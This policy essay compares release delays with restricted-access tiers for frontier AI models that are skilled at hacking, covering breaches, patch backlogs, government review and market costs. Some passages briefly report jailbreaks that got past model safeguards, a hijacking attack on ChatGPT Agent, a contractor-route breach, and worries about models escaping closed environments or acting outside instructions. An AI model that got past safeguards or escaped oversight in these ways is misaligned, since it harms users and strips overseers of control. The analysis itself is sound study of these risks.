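Medicine has a longer record of restricting a product to registered people. Isotretinoin treats severe acne but can cause serious birth defects. Since March 2006 the American iPLEDGE programme has required patients, prescribers and pharmacies to register. Patients who could become pregnant must take regular pregnancy tests and agree to use two forms of contraception, or abstain from sex, before they can collect each month's supply.

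*The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure in an integrated health care system* (Shin and colleagues, 2011) compared patients of the health provider Kaiser Permanente in Southern California before and after iPLEDGE replaced a looser scheme. Exposed pregnancies fell from 3.11 to 2.67 per 1,000 courses of treatment, a drop of about 14% that could easily have been chance.

Tkachenko and colleagues (*JAMA Dermatology*, 2019) counted such pregnancies reported to the Food and Drug Administration. Reports peaked at 768 in 2006 and ranged from 218 to 310 a year between 2011 and 2017. They do not show how many people took the drug each year, so the fall may not mean that pregnancy during treatment became less likely. The new programme may also have led doctors to report more pregnancies at first, which would exaggerate the later fall. The Kaiser study is better evidence because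 it includes the number of courses of treatment. It still cannot show what would have happened without any restrictions, because the earlier scheme also required pregnancy tests.

The pregnancies in the Kaiser study were among patients with legitimate prescriptions. iPLEDGE could confirm patients' identities and their promises to use contraception, but it could not make them use it. A developer that vets a security firm has a similar problem, because it can't make the firm use the model as promised. Stricter checks on applicants may therefore achieve less than better monitoring of people who already have access, which AI providers, unlike pharmacists, can do.

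The comparison overstates how well AI tiers work, because most isotretinoin patients want to avoid the harm, while an attacker wants to cause it and will try to get round the rules.

### States, gangs and lone novices

A capable state can try all seven routes at once. It can place an employee with a trusted partner, buy accounts through front companies and attack the developer's servers, and it has the hardware to run any open model. Ansari found no control adequate against a state that runs a model itself, and adds that anyone who can fine-tune a model can remove its built-in protections. Access limits can slow a state down and make its work more likely to be noticed, but they will probably not keep it out for long if it badly wants a particular model.

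A criminal group has less patience and money, so it is more likely to buy a stolen account or use an open model. The cost of running an open model is no longer much of an obstacle. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on users who had not yet updated, at roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. An access tier probably stops such a group for about as long as open-weight models take to catch up, and perhaps for less time if someone sells access.

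Vetting works best against a lone novice, who has no professional record or front company. The novice may also be unable to find a jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours. But publishing a model removes those obstacles, even for people without access to a data centre. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card matched the performance of leading models within a year. The Discord group also shows why people shouldn't be judged by skill alone, since one member got further through a job at a contractor than most professional hackers could have got from outside.

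### Which leaks a delay stops

During a delay that applies to everyone outside the developer, there are no customer accounts to borrow, no public version to jailbreak and no answers for rivals to distil. In this respect a full delay is more secure than even a small access tier. But staff, contractors and official testers may still have access, and the Mythos breach came through a contractor. Quiroz-Gutierrez also notes that the public first learned of the model because Anthropic left details about it in an open database before releasing anything.

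A thief can steal a model's weights whether or not it has been released. A rival can also publish an equally able model before a release delay ends, depending on the length of the delay. An open model took five months to match Mythos 5, so a rival will rarely match a model during a 30-day review. A year-long ban would almost certainly outlast the lag for hacking skills, unless open models stopped improving.

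When a short delay ends, every route to the model that needs a running service opens on the same day. With an access tier, some unauthorized people get in from the first day, but the tier can still keep most people out for months. Developers often combine the two, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, whose 13-day delay was only as secure as the partners who already had the model.

### Measuring how often the limits fail

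Better data would make it much easier to settle the disagreement about whether access tiers prevent unauthorised use. For each tier, developers could publish the number of approved users, the confirmed cases of unauthorised use and the time it took to notice each one. The Mythos breach may have gone unnoticed for as long as two weeks. An outside auditor should check the figures, because a developer that reports no cases may not have looked for any.

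Estimating the leaks that nobody has found is harder, but there is a standard method. Suppose two teams search the same tier separately for accounts that excluded people control. One finds 60, the other finds 50, and 30 accounts are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's accounts, so it probably found about half of all of them. The total would be

60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100.

The two teams together found 80 accounts, so about 20 would remain hidden. This estimate assumes that an account missed by one team is no more likely to be missed by the other. But both teams might well miss a foreign spy with excellent papers, in which case more accounts would remain hidden.

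Independent testers could also apply under false names, with the agreement of the company or a regulator. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, did this in 2007 to test the licensing of radioactive materials. Its investigators invented a company and got a federal licence within 28 days. They withdrew a second application, to the state of Maryland, after officials there said they would inspect the premises. The test exposed a serious weakness in federal licensing and showed that inspecting the premises would have caught the fake company.

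If testers sent 200 convincing false applications to Anthropic's Red Team Access and all were rejected, the true acceptance rate for similar applications would probably be below 1.5%, at 95% confidence. If 20 were accepted, Anthropic would have good reason to tighten its checks before adding more members. OpenAI could run the same test on Daybreak Red, which would also show whether applicants rejected by one company can get into the other's program.

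## What does a delay achieve that limited access does not?

Limited access can be better than a full delay, even if it leaks, if the few people who have the model use the time well. A delay is supposed to let officials test the model, the developer improve its safeguards, and defenders prepare for what it can do. Each takes time, but they don't all require keeping the model from everyone.

### The adaptation buffer

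The best-known argument about giving defenders time is *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) by Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member. It responds to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models from malicious users by tracking chips, securing model weights and strengthening safeguards. Toner agreed that some people will attempt AI-assisted attacks and that a single attack could be catastrophic, but she doubted that anyone could block access indefinitely.

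Toner's reason is that training the very best model costs more every year, while matching any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. A government that wants to follow the best models can therefore watch a few large clusters. If it wants to stop everyone from getting a model with one particular ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, it has to watch more people and machines each year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to scrutinise anyone with a large plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* says that even the real effort against nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation, and that it had the advantage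 that bombs depend on enriched uranium.

Toner would instead treat the gap between the best models and the widely available ones as an *adaptation buffer*, a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. A government can lengthen the buffer by slowing a model's spread or by forecasting a dangerous skill earlier. For cybersecurity, Toner suggests training infrastructure operators, building defensive tools with the best models and planning how to recover from an attack. The suggestions for biology include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and improving vaccine production. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged more work on adaptation to complement limits on what models can do.

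Only some of these preparations need the model. A stockpile of masks is just as useful if no virologist has ever used the model, so a full delay helps biological defence nearly as much as limited access would. A biosecurity specialist who replied to Toner wanted to concentrate on the point where digital designs become physical molecules, and DNA suppliers can check their orders at that point without a frontier model. A hospital's software supplier, however, has to fix flaws that nobody has found yet, and the new model may be the best tool for finding them.

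Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang see the danger of a single catastrophic attack as a reason to keep attackers from ever getting the model. Preparation that stops most attacks may not be enough if one that gets through starts a pandemic. Toner accepts that the buffer could be too short if someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes an already public model much better at hacking, or if AI advances so fast that several threats arrive together. She leaves out the danger of AI systems escaping human control, because people have little experience of adapting to that.

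One approving reader added that automation "isn't automatic". Having a better model than the attacker's does not protect a hospital until someone has used it to find the flaws, then written and installed the fixes. The events of 2026 showed how much work that takes.

### What defenders did with early access

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had the clearest success. Mozilla gave Mythos Preview parts of Firefox's code and asked the model to find a bug and build a test case that triggered it. Running the test case ruled out false alarms. Engineers then removed duplicates, judged how serious each bug was and wrote the fixes.

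Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Mythos Preview found 271 of the bugs Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, meaning that ordinary use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger them. An attacker would usually have to combine several to take over a computer. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs across all its April releases, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code.

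If Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from everyone, Mozilla would probably have found far fewer of these bugs that month. Anthropic says the 271 bugs were over ten times as many as Mozilla found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6, an older public model. That comparison somewhat overstates the new model's contribution, because Mozilla had also improved its methods. Mozilla had first built its system with public models, so it was ready to use the stronger model when it got access.

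Most of Anthropic's roughly 50 partners each found hundreds of serious flaws in the first month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. These companies own their code and employ people to repair it. Open-source projects often rely on volunteers, and their repairs have been much slower. The table uses Anthropic's (2026) running count of the open-source flaws its models have found. The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026).

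| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The share doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers patched 532 flaws in the 164 days between the two counts, or about 3.2 a day. At that rate they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog. The true backlog is probably smaller, since some reports are mistaken or too minor to fix and Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release quietly.

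Anthropic's models found possible flaws faster than people could check and patch them. By November the models had produced 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 reports that the firms had checked, plus another 3,225 that they had not. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic in May to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

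At the November count, open-source maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Two days later, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open model that matched Mythos 5 at hacking. A longer delay would have given maintainers more time, but with a full delay they would also have had fewer reports to work on.

A company that controls its own code can patch flaws quickly even with a weaker model. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. This slightly weakens the case for restricted access, since defenders can do a lot with public models. It weakens the case for a full delay more, because the main shortage was of people to make repairs, and a delay would not add any.

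Anthropic's figures have also drawn criticism. About five months into Project Glasswing, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Anthropic's headline total of 421 patched flaws with its detailed ledger, which marked only 202 as fixed. Among findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, but the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. At curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, only one of five reported findings was a real vulnerability. Garrity still thinks AI tools are very valuable for finding flaws.

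In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the veteran security writer Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The AI Security Institute's tests count against that claim, since Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. But Schneier is right that outsiders cannot check most of the findings. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details until users have had time to update, but this means outsiders have to rely on the company's account during the months when the restriction is in force.

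### From a patch to an updated computer

A patch protects people only after they install it. Anthropic warns that its count of patched flaws does not show whether users have installed the patches, and neither Anthropic nor Mozilla gives an installation rate for these fixes. So the number of flaws fixed is an upper limit on the protection early access provided.

Software companies are sending out more fixes. In *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026*, Ullrich (2026) counted 622 vulnerabilities in that month's update, excluding those in the browser engine that Microsoft takes from Google. Rapid7's *Patch Tuesday* (2025) counted 172 in the October 2025 update. The two may have counted differently, and neither figure shows how many of the flaws AI found, but an increase of this size means far more work for anyone who has to test updates before installing them.

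Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Epoch AI's Firefox test showed that an open model can do this cheaply. A home user's browser may update itself within days, while a hospital may wait months before it can restart a scanner to install a patch. A head start for software makers does little for that hospital unless somebody helps it install the fixes.

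### The federal clearinghouse

The US government set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle under Executive Order 14409 to handle the flood of reports. If three banks use the same model to scan the same open-source library and find the same flaw, Gold Eagle is meant to confirm that the flaw is real, merge the reports and tell the maintainer how urgent it is. It sends reports through a platform that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) already used. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the new system adds to existing disclosure programmes without replacing them.

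The White House had given agencies 30 days to form the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, and launched it on 14 July, six weeks after the order. The White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had already begun to collect and rank flaws, but gave no figures for reports received or flaws fixed. Outsiders can at least dispute Anthropic's numbers, whereas for Gold Eagle they have had little more than a description of what it is supposed to do.

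Gold Eagle relies on voluntary cooperation. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), it mainly coordinates repairs and does not direct companies to make them. Companies may also hesitate to tell the government about flaws they haven't fixed. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, wants clearer legal protection for companies that report such flaws. Wiley warned in September that the main law protecting companies that share such information was due to expire at the end of the month.

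In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown but expected some help in deciding what to fix first. An expert quoted by CPO Magazine warned that without money for repairs, Gold Eagle would be "a faster funnel into the same clogged pipe". Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* argues that the government and most companies still lack basic procedures for handling reported flaws.

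Those criticisms fit the open-source figures. If maintainers could fix flaws twice as fast, they would do two months' work in one. Paying more people to write and install patches could therefore add as much to the buffer as an extra month of delay, without making the public wait for the model. Anthropic said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and deploying the fixes.

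### What official testers found before release

Government testers have found weaknesses in models before release, but this has not always prevented the release. In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and reported that publicly known jailbreaks routinely got past its safeguards. Anthropic released it anyway. That may have been reasonable for a model with limited dangerous skills, but it shows that testing protects people only if somebody acts on the results.

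Testers sometimes learn more after a release. In September 2025 OpenAI described two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. US government testers at CAISI had combined the flaws with a trick that hijacked the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. Early access had helped the testers understand the system's design, but they carried out this attack on the released product. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

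British and American officials both tested Fable 5 before its launch in June 2026, yet Amazon's researchers soon found a way past its safeguards. CAISI tested the GPT-5.6 models during their preview, but no public evidence shows that it found a reason to hold them back longer. The government's framework is secret, so testers may have found problems that developers fixed without disclosing them. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds asked for more rigorous federal testing, including tests of whether models can escape the closed environments where developers run them (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

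None of this testing required the developer to deny access to trusted partners, or even to delay public access. For example, officials could have tested Mythos Preview during the six weeks when Anthropic's staff were using it before the announcement. A full delay is more useful before the release of open weights, when reviewers start late, or when they suspect that the model might act outside its instructions on a partner's systems.

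Testing to a deadline has its own risk. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration has had target dates for deciding on new drugs. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), found that approvals bunched up just before those dates. The odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline as for drugs approved at other times. Few drugs were withdrawn, so the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8).

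FDA staff disputed some of the data, but Carpenter and other colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2012 study. The deadline may have pushed reviewers into hasty approvals, or difficult drugs may take longer to review and cause more problems later. Either explanation suggests a risk in using fixed review windows for AI models. A model that reviewers are still unsure about on day 29 deserves more caution than one they cleared in a week, but under a fixed 30-day window both could be released to the public on day 31. The developer could instead release the model they are unsure about to a few partners, which would give reviewers more time before the public gets it.

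### Improving safeguards during a wait

Developers also use delays to strengthen safeguards, as Anthropic did with its new classifier while Fable 5 was offline. Selected organisations regained access to Mythos 5 several days before the public version returned, so their work could continue.

A developer needs outsiders to test its safeguards. Skilled testers attack a safeguard to find where it fails, and ordinary customers' use shows how often it blocks harmless requests. Anthropic's new classifier raised extra false alarms in everyday coding, which a trial with a few hundred programmers would probably have revealed within days. A developer that gives no outsiders access has to guess from its own staff's experience.

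To improve a model's safeguards, a developer has to keep the unfinished public version from most people, but rarely from everyone. The exception is when a safeguard's first failure would be disastrous. A developer might reasonably refuse to let even a hundred outsiders test a biology model until its own staff and official testers could no longer find ways around the model's safeguards.

### Thirty, 45 and 90 days

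In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures that length by how long the task takes a skilled human, and counts the tasks that a model completes half the time. If a month has 30 days, 3.6 months is 108 days, and the frontier grows over *d* days by a factor of

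2^(d/108).

The table applies this to the main lengths of delay that governments and lawmakers have proposed. The last column starts from 27 hours, the highest figure METR gave for a public model in November.

| Delay | Growth of the frontier | A 27-hour task length becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.21 times | 33 hours |
| 45 days | 1.33 times | 36 hours |
| 90 days | 1.78 times | 48 hours |

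A delayed model stays the same during the delay, and the growth factors show how much stronger the newest models could be by the time the public gets the delayed one, if the trend continues. After 30 days, a test report still describes something close to the frontier, but after 90 the developer may have a model that handles tasks nearly twice as long, and the reviewers' conclusions may not apply to it. METR's tasks are mostly about software, so the growth factors can't be read as increases in danger, and they provide little information about biology.

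These periods are also short compared with the time it takes to repair software. The convention is to publish details of a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. A 30-day window is therefore long enough to fix some urgent flaws but too short for the ordinary process of reporting, patching and updating, so it is more useful for testing a model than for preparing the world for its release.

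### Comparing a month of delay with a month of limited access

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gives the public 1 unit of benefit a month, and that releasing it immediately carries a 5% chance of a disaster that would do 100 units of harm. The expected harm from the disaster is 5 units.

If the developer withholds the model from everyone for a month, testers and engineers reduce the chance of disaster to 4%. This saves 1 in expected harm and costs 1 in lost benefits:

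(5% − 4%) × 100 − 1 = 0.

On these numbers, the delay is exactly as good as immediate release.

Now suppose the developer spends the month giving access to trusted partners only. They obtain 0.4 of the usual benefit, so the public loses 0.6. Because the partners also use the model to fix flaws, the chance of disaster falls further, to 3%. But limited access adds a new danger, that somebody gets the model through a partner and causes the same disaster during the month. If the chance of such a disastrous leak is *q*, the net gain is

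(5% − 3%) × 100 − 0.6 − 100q = 1.4 − 100q.

Limited access is better than the delay if *q*, the chance of a leak that ends in disaster, is below 1.4%. Such leaks are much rarer than leaks in general. The people who got into Mythos Preview in April, for example, apparently did no harm with it. Even if some outsider is almost certain to get in, limited access is still better if fewer than about one leak in 70 ends in disaster.

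The assumption that matters most is how much the partners repair. The table changes it and leaves everything else alone.

| Chance of disaster after a month of limited access | Gain before counting leaks | Limited access beats the delay if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.4 | 1.4% |
| 4% | 0.4 | 0.4% |
| 4.5% | −0.1 | Never |

If the partners' work adds nothing to what testers and engineers would have achieved anyway, the chance stays at 4% and the acceptable risk of a disastrous leak falls to 0.4%. If the chance is instead 4.5%, for instance because looking after partners distracts the developer from its own safety work, the delay is better even if nothing leaks. How much benefit partners keep matters less. If they got no benefit from the month, limited access would still be better whenever *q* was below 1%.

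For hacking skills, the first row is plausible where partners, like Mozilla, have their own code and engineers and a product that updates itself. The second row is closer to the open-source record, where most reported flaws were still unpatched after seven months. In biology, partners can do less to protect everyone else within a month, and a leak could be far worse, so a full delay is easier to justify.

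The calculation also assumes that the disaster comes from misuse. If the danger is that the model acts on its own, the delay looks better, because giving partners access increases the number of systems the model could damage, and the partners may not be able to fix the cause. The developer would still have to work on that danger during the delay, since its own staff may be using the same model throughout.

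### Why the developer's incentives matter

The example assumes the model's design is fixed, but a developer that expects a review may design its product differently. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles study this in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), using an economic model in which nobody knows beforehand how much harm a new algorithm will do to people other than its developer and users. They find that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing is enough to produce the best outcome for society. When tests are cheap, combining testing with liability for the harm comes close to that outcome, even if a developer cannot pay for all the damage it causes.

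An authority that approves any model that does more good than harm can still let a developer choose the worse of two models. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer can build a cautious model that earns it 10 and causes an expected harm of 2 to others, or a bold one that earns it 12 and causes an expected harm of 9. The authority would approve either, and the developer would choose the bold one because it earns more. Society's net gain would then be 3 instead of 8.

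If the developer has to pay for the harm, it expects to keep 8 from the cautious model and 3 from the bold one, so it builds the cautious one. Testing deals with the disasters that liability alone would miss because they cost more than the developer is worth. An authority can keep a model off the market if tests show that it might cause such a disaster, without having to collect damages afterwards.

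The result depends on tests that are both cheap and informative. Tests for dangerous AI skills are getting more expensive as models improve, and a test that misses a rare failure gives the developer false confidence. Liability would also affect the choice between a delay and limited access, because a developer that had to pay for a disastrous leak would have a reason to admit fewer partners or to wait. The developer also usually knows more than a regulator about how likely such a leak is.

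## What the restrictions cost, and who pays

A delay withholds a model's benefits from everyone outside the developer for the same period. An access tier lets some of those people have the benefits, which reduces the total loss but puts everyone without access at a disadvantage to those who have it.

| Group | Under an access tier or country limit | Under a delay for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | No access, perhaps with no end date, or identity checks and logging | The same wait as everyone else |
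| Defenders without special access | Partners can fix their software first | No outside defender has the tool |
| Foreign allies | Access may depend on another government | The same wait as American users |
| Smaller developers | Larger competitors may become partners first | Each review takes staff they can hardly spare |
| The restricted company | Sales to approved users only, and the expense of vetting them | No outside sales until release |
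| Its rivals | New customers whom the company turned away | Time to catch up, unless the same rule covers them |

### Users who lost a model overnight

Withdrawing a model can cost a customer more than delaying it for the same number of days, because a company that has built a product on the model has to rebuild it. After the order of 12 June, Willison (2026) ran a script that kept sending requests to Fable 5 until his access ended at 9:59 that evening, Eastern time. The extra cost of withdrawal was probably small in this case, because the public had only had Fable 5 for three days and Anthropic's older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed online, as Fortune (2026) reported.

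Spending data also suggest that most businesses could manage without Fable 5. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reports figures from Ramp, which tracks its business customers' spending on AI. After Fable 5 returned, it made up only 6% of the tokens (the word fragments AI companies charge for) that those customers bought from Anthropic. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, thinks businesses won't pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough. The delay to GPT-5.6 may have affected more people, since its strongest version, Sol, later made up 25% of the tokens that businesses bought from OpenAI. But that delay lasted only 13 days, and most of those customers had never used the model.

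### Defenders and their competitors

Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, signed the security specialists' letter against the June order. He told Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, that companies use the same models to find flaws in their own code, so taking the models offline hurts defenders as well as attackers. Any restriction that covers defenders hurts them in this way, and an access tier also changes how defenders compete with one another.

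Suppose two security firms bid to test a bank's systems, and only one has access to Mythos. If that firm can finish in two days what takes the other two weeks, it can charge less and still earn more. The bank will probably choose it even if the other firm has better engineers. Delaying the release for everyone would leave the firms on equal terms, but the bank would wait two weeks for results from either one. Tiered access helps the bank but hurts the excluded firm, which may lose the clients and income it would need to qualify for access later.

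### Allies and foreign staff

The European Union's experience shows how an access tier can make an ally dependent on decisions in another country. In May, The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* described a growing divide, with important American organisations getting frontier systems before their European counterparts. Paul Timmers, a former European Commission official, warned that selective distribution creates "a bottleneck for access to this power". At that stage, Anthropic still formally decided who got access to its model.

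On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join Project Glasswing. Eleven days later, the export order blocked its access. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported that by 25 June the EU was negotiating with the White House to regain access. The list of approved organisations released the next day did not include ENISA.

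The interruption was short, but it makes the tool less useful even after access returns. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* argues that AI can transform defenders' work only if their access is reliable and uninterrupted. An agency that might lose a model overnight has to keep paying for its older tools and the people who know how to use them, in addition to the model.

The order also cut off non-American employees of American companies, including Anthropic's own. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the American law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies' customers to consider whether they needed to control access by their own users' nationality. An American bank might have to collect its engineers' immigration details to decide who could use a coding tool. Delaying a model's release would not create that work, nor would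 an access tier that admits whole organisations.

Chatham House notes that the order also shut out foreign safety institutes, so the UK's AI Security Institute lost access while Anthropic was repairing safeguards the institute had helped to test.

*What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) reports that politicians in France and the Netherlands responded with calls for AI sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign systems. RUSI lists projects that fit this aim, such as a British model planned with the arms company BAE Systems and a European Commission package of technology proposals. Projects that large take many months to prepare, so the June order can hardly have started them, though it gave supporters a new argument. If allies build their own models mainly as insurance against another cut-off, part of that expense is a cost of the restrictions.

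### Did customers move to Chinese models?

The American government does not control Chinese developers, so a restriction on an American model could lead its customers to switch to Chinese models. Forkast claims that this happened in 2026 and that companies were "effectively routing around" the limits on American models. Much of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch between hundreds of models.

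American companies' use of Chinese models on OpenRouter grew quickly, but the jump came four months before the June order. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese models received more than 30% of these companies' tokens in every week from 8 February, compared with an average of 11% over the preceding twelve months.

The blog post *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) examines OpenRouter's traffic in the weeks around the shutdown. It concludes that GLM, a model family from the Chinese company Z.ai, took most of the share Anthropic lost. The table groups the post's figures by developer.

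| Share of tokens sent to models on OpenRouter | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| Others | 0.2% | 0.1% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

Anthropic's share fell by 3.1 percentage points from the week of Fable 5's release to the end of June. But the four Chinese developers other than GLM's lost a combined 8.5 points in the same period, so GLM's new users may have come mostly from other Chinese models. The combined share of all five Chinese developers fell slightly, from 67.6% to 65.8%. Some of the "others" may also be Chinese, so the total Chinese share could have risen.

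Anthropic's traffic rose from about 4.6 trillion tokens in the week before Fable's release to about 6 trillion in the week of the release, and then fell to about 5.6 trillion in the last week of June. The shutdown therefore seems to have driven away some of the new business that Fable brought, but few existing customers.

These figures are rough. The post gives GLM no share in early June but reports that an older GLM model was receiving about 63 billion tokens a day, which would be nearly 2% of the total. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June at a tenth of Fable's price, so it would probably have won users that month even if Fable had stayed online.

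Price explains the longer trend well. OpenRouter's analyst says that Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading American ones. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*, the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive says the switch saves millions. DigitalToday notes that several American AI companies had also switched from flat subscriptions to charging by the token, so business customers felt the cost of each task more directly.

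Ramp's figures cover a different group, companies that pay for AI tools through ordinary business accounts. The share paying for platforms that serve open and Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July. But in July, the month after the shutdown, Anthropic's share rose 1.1 points to 43.5% of businesses, the largest gain of any company. These results are compatible with OpenRouter's, because a company can keep its Claude subscription and send its bulk work to DeepSeek.

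The restrictions may still have pushed some developers to try a Chinese model sooner. Measuring this would require comparing customers who had used Fable 5 before the shutdown with similar customers who had not, but the available data include only totals.

### What the shutdown cost Anthropic

Anthropic has not published a figure for sales lost in June. In its prospectus for a public share offering, described in Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), the company warns of "material revenue losses" from the president's February order that agencies stop using its models and from the Pentagon's supply-chain designation. For the June order, it mentions possible damage to its reputation and the risk of similar orders.

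The lost sales can be roughly estimated from Anthropic's revenue, which was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the second, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Fable 5 accounted for 11.4% of what Ramp's customers spent on Anthropic's models. If the same share applied to all of Anthropic's revenue, 18 days of Fable sales would have been worth about $260 million at the second quarter's average rate, or $375 million at the third quarter's, which is about 2% of a quarter's revenue in either case. The real loss was probably smaller, because customers who went back to Opus 4.8 were still paying Anthropic.

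Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter. Mowshowitz attributes this to customers' dislike of several Opus models, Fable's data-retention problems and strong competition from OpenAI, and does not mention the shutdown as a cause. Fable was back on sale by then, so the shutdown could have slowed growth only through customers who had left or lost trust.

Investors worried more about what the government might do next. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called government control of releases "hugely bearish" and expected lower valuations for AI companies. The most detailed estimate comes from the forecasting company FutureSearch, in *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). FutureSearch left its median prediction for Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2027 unchanged at $93 billion. But it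 cut its estimated chance of Anthropic going public by 21 May 2027 from about 88% to 78%, and its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's market value from $750 billion to $627 billion. After the order ended, it raised the pessimistic estimate to about $720 billion.

Those numbers are one forecaster's judgement, and other news was affecting valuations at the same time. But later events fit the small estimate better than Kedrosky's warning, at least for Anthropic, which priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks before the median date FutureSearch had given during the shutdown.

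Rivals can gain from such an order, but they must also expect to face one themselves. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst quoted by Roytburg, predicted a "chilling effect" in which OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 ten days later, though only to about 20 partners. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, thought such orders endangered the rapid leapfrogging between developers that has driven progress. If officials delay one company's new model, its competitors have less reason to hurry with theirs, unless they are Chinese and face no such delay.

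### Smaller developers and the August framework

A review takes about as much work for a small company as for a large one, so it burdens the small company more. OpenAI could keep experts in Washington to answer questions about GPT-5.6. If a review needed six engineers for a month, it would occupy a fifth of the staff at a 30-person developer but only 0.2% at one with 3,000. A longer window widens this gap because the small company may have no other product to sell while it waits.

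The administration seems to have spared some smaller developers that burden. People familiar with its August framework told Nolan that it covers leading-edge closed models that pose national security risks, and that open-weight models appear to be outside it. Some observers think this helps developers who are trying to catch up, since they face fewer obstacles. Others fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models. Even companies that work with open weights weren't sure whether they could submit an open-weight model.

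Which effect is stronger depends on the customers. A hospital or a bank may want to show its own regulator that officials have looked at the model it uses. A startup choosing by price probably won't care. The fear would be easier to assess if the government published what a review involves, because a model that officials have tested for 30 days has not necessarily passed anything.

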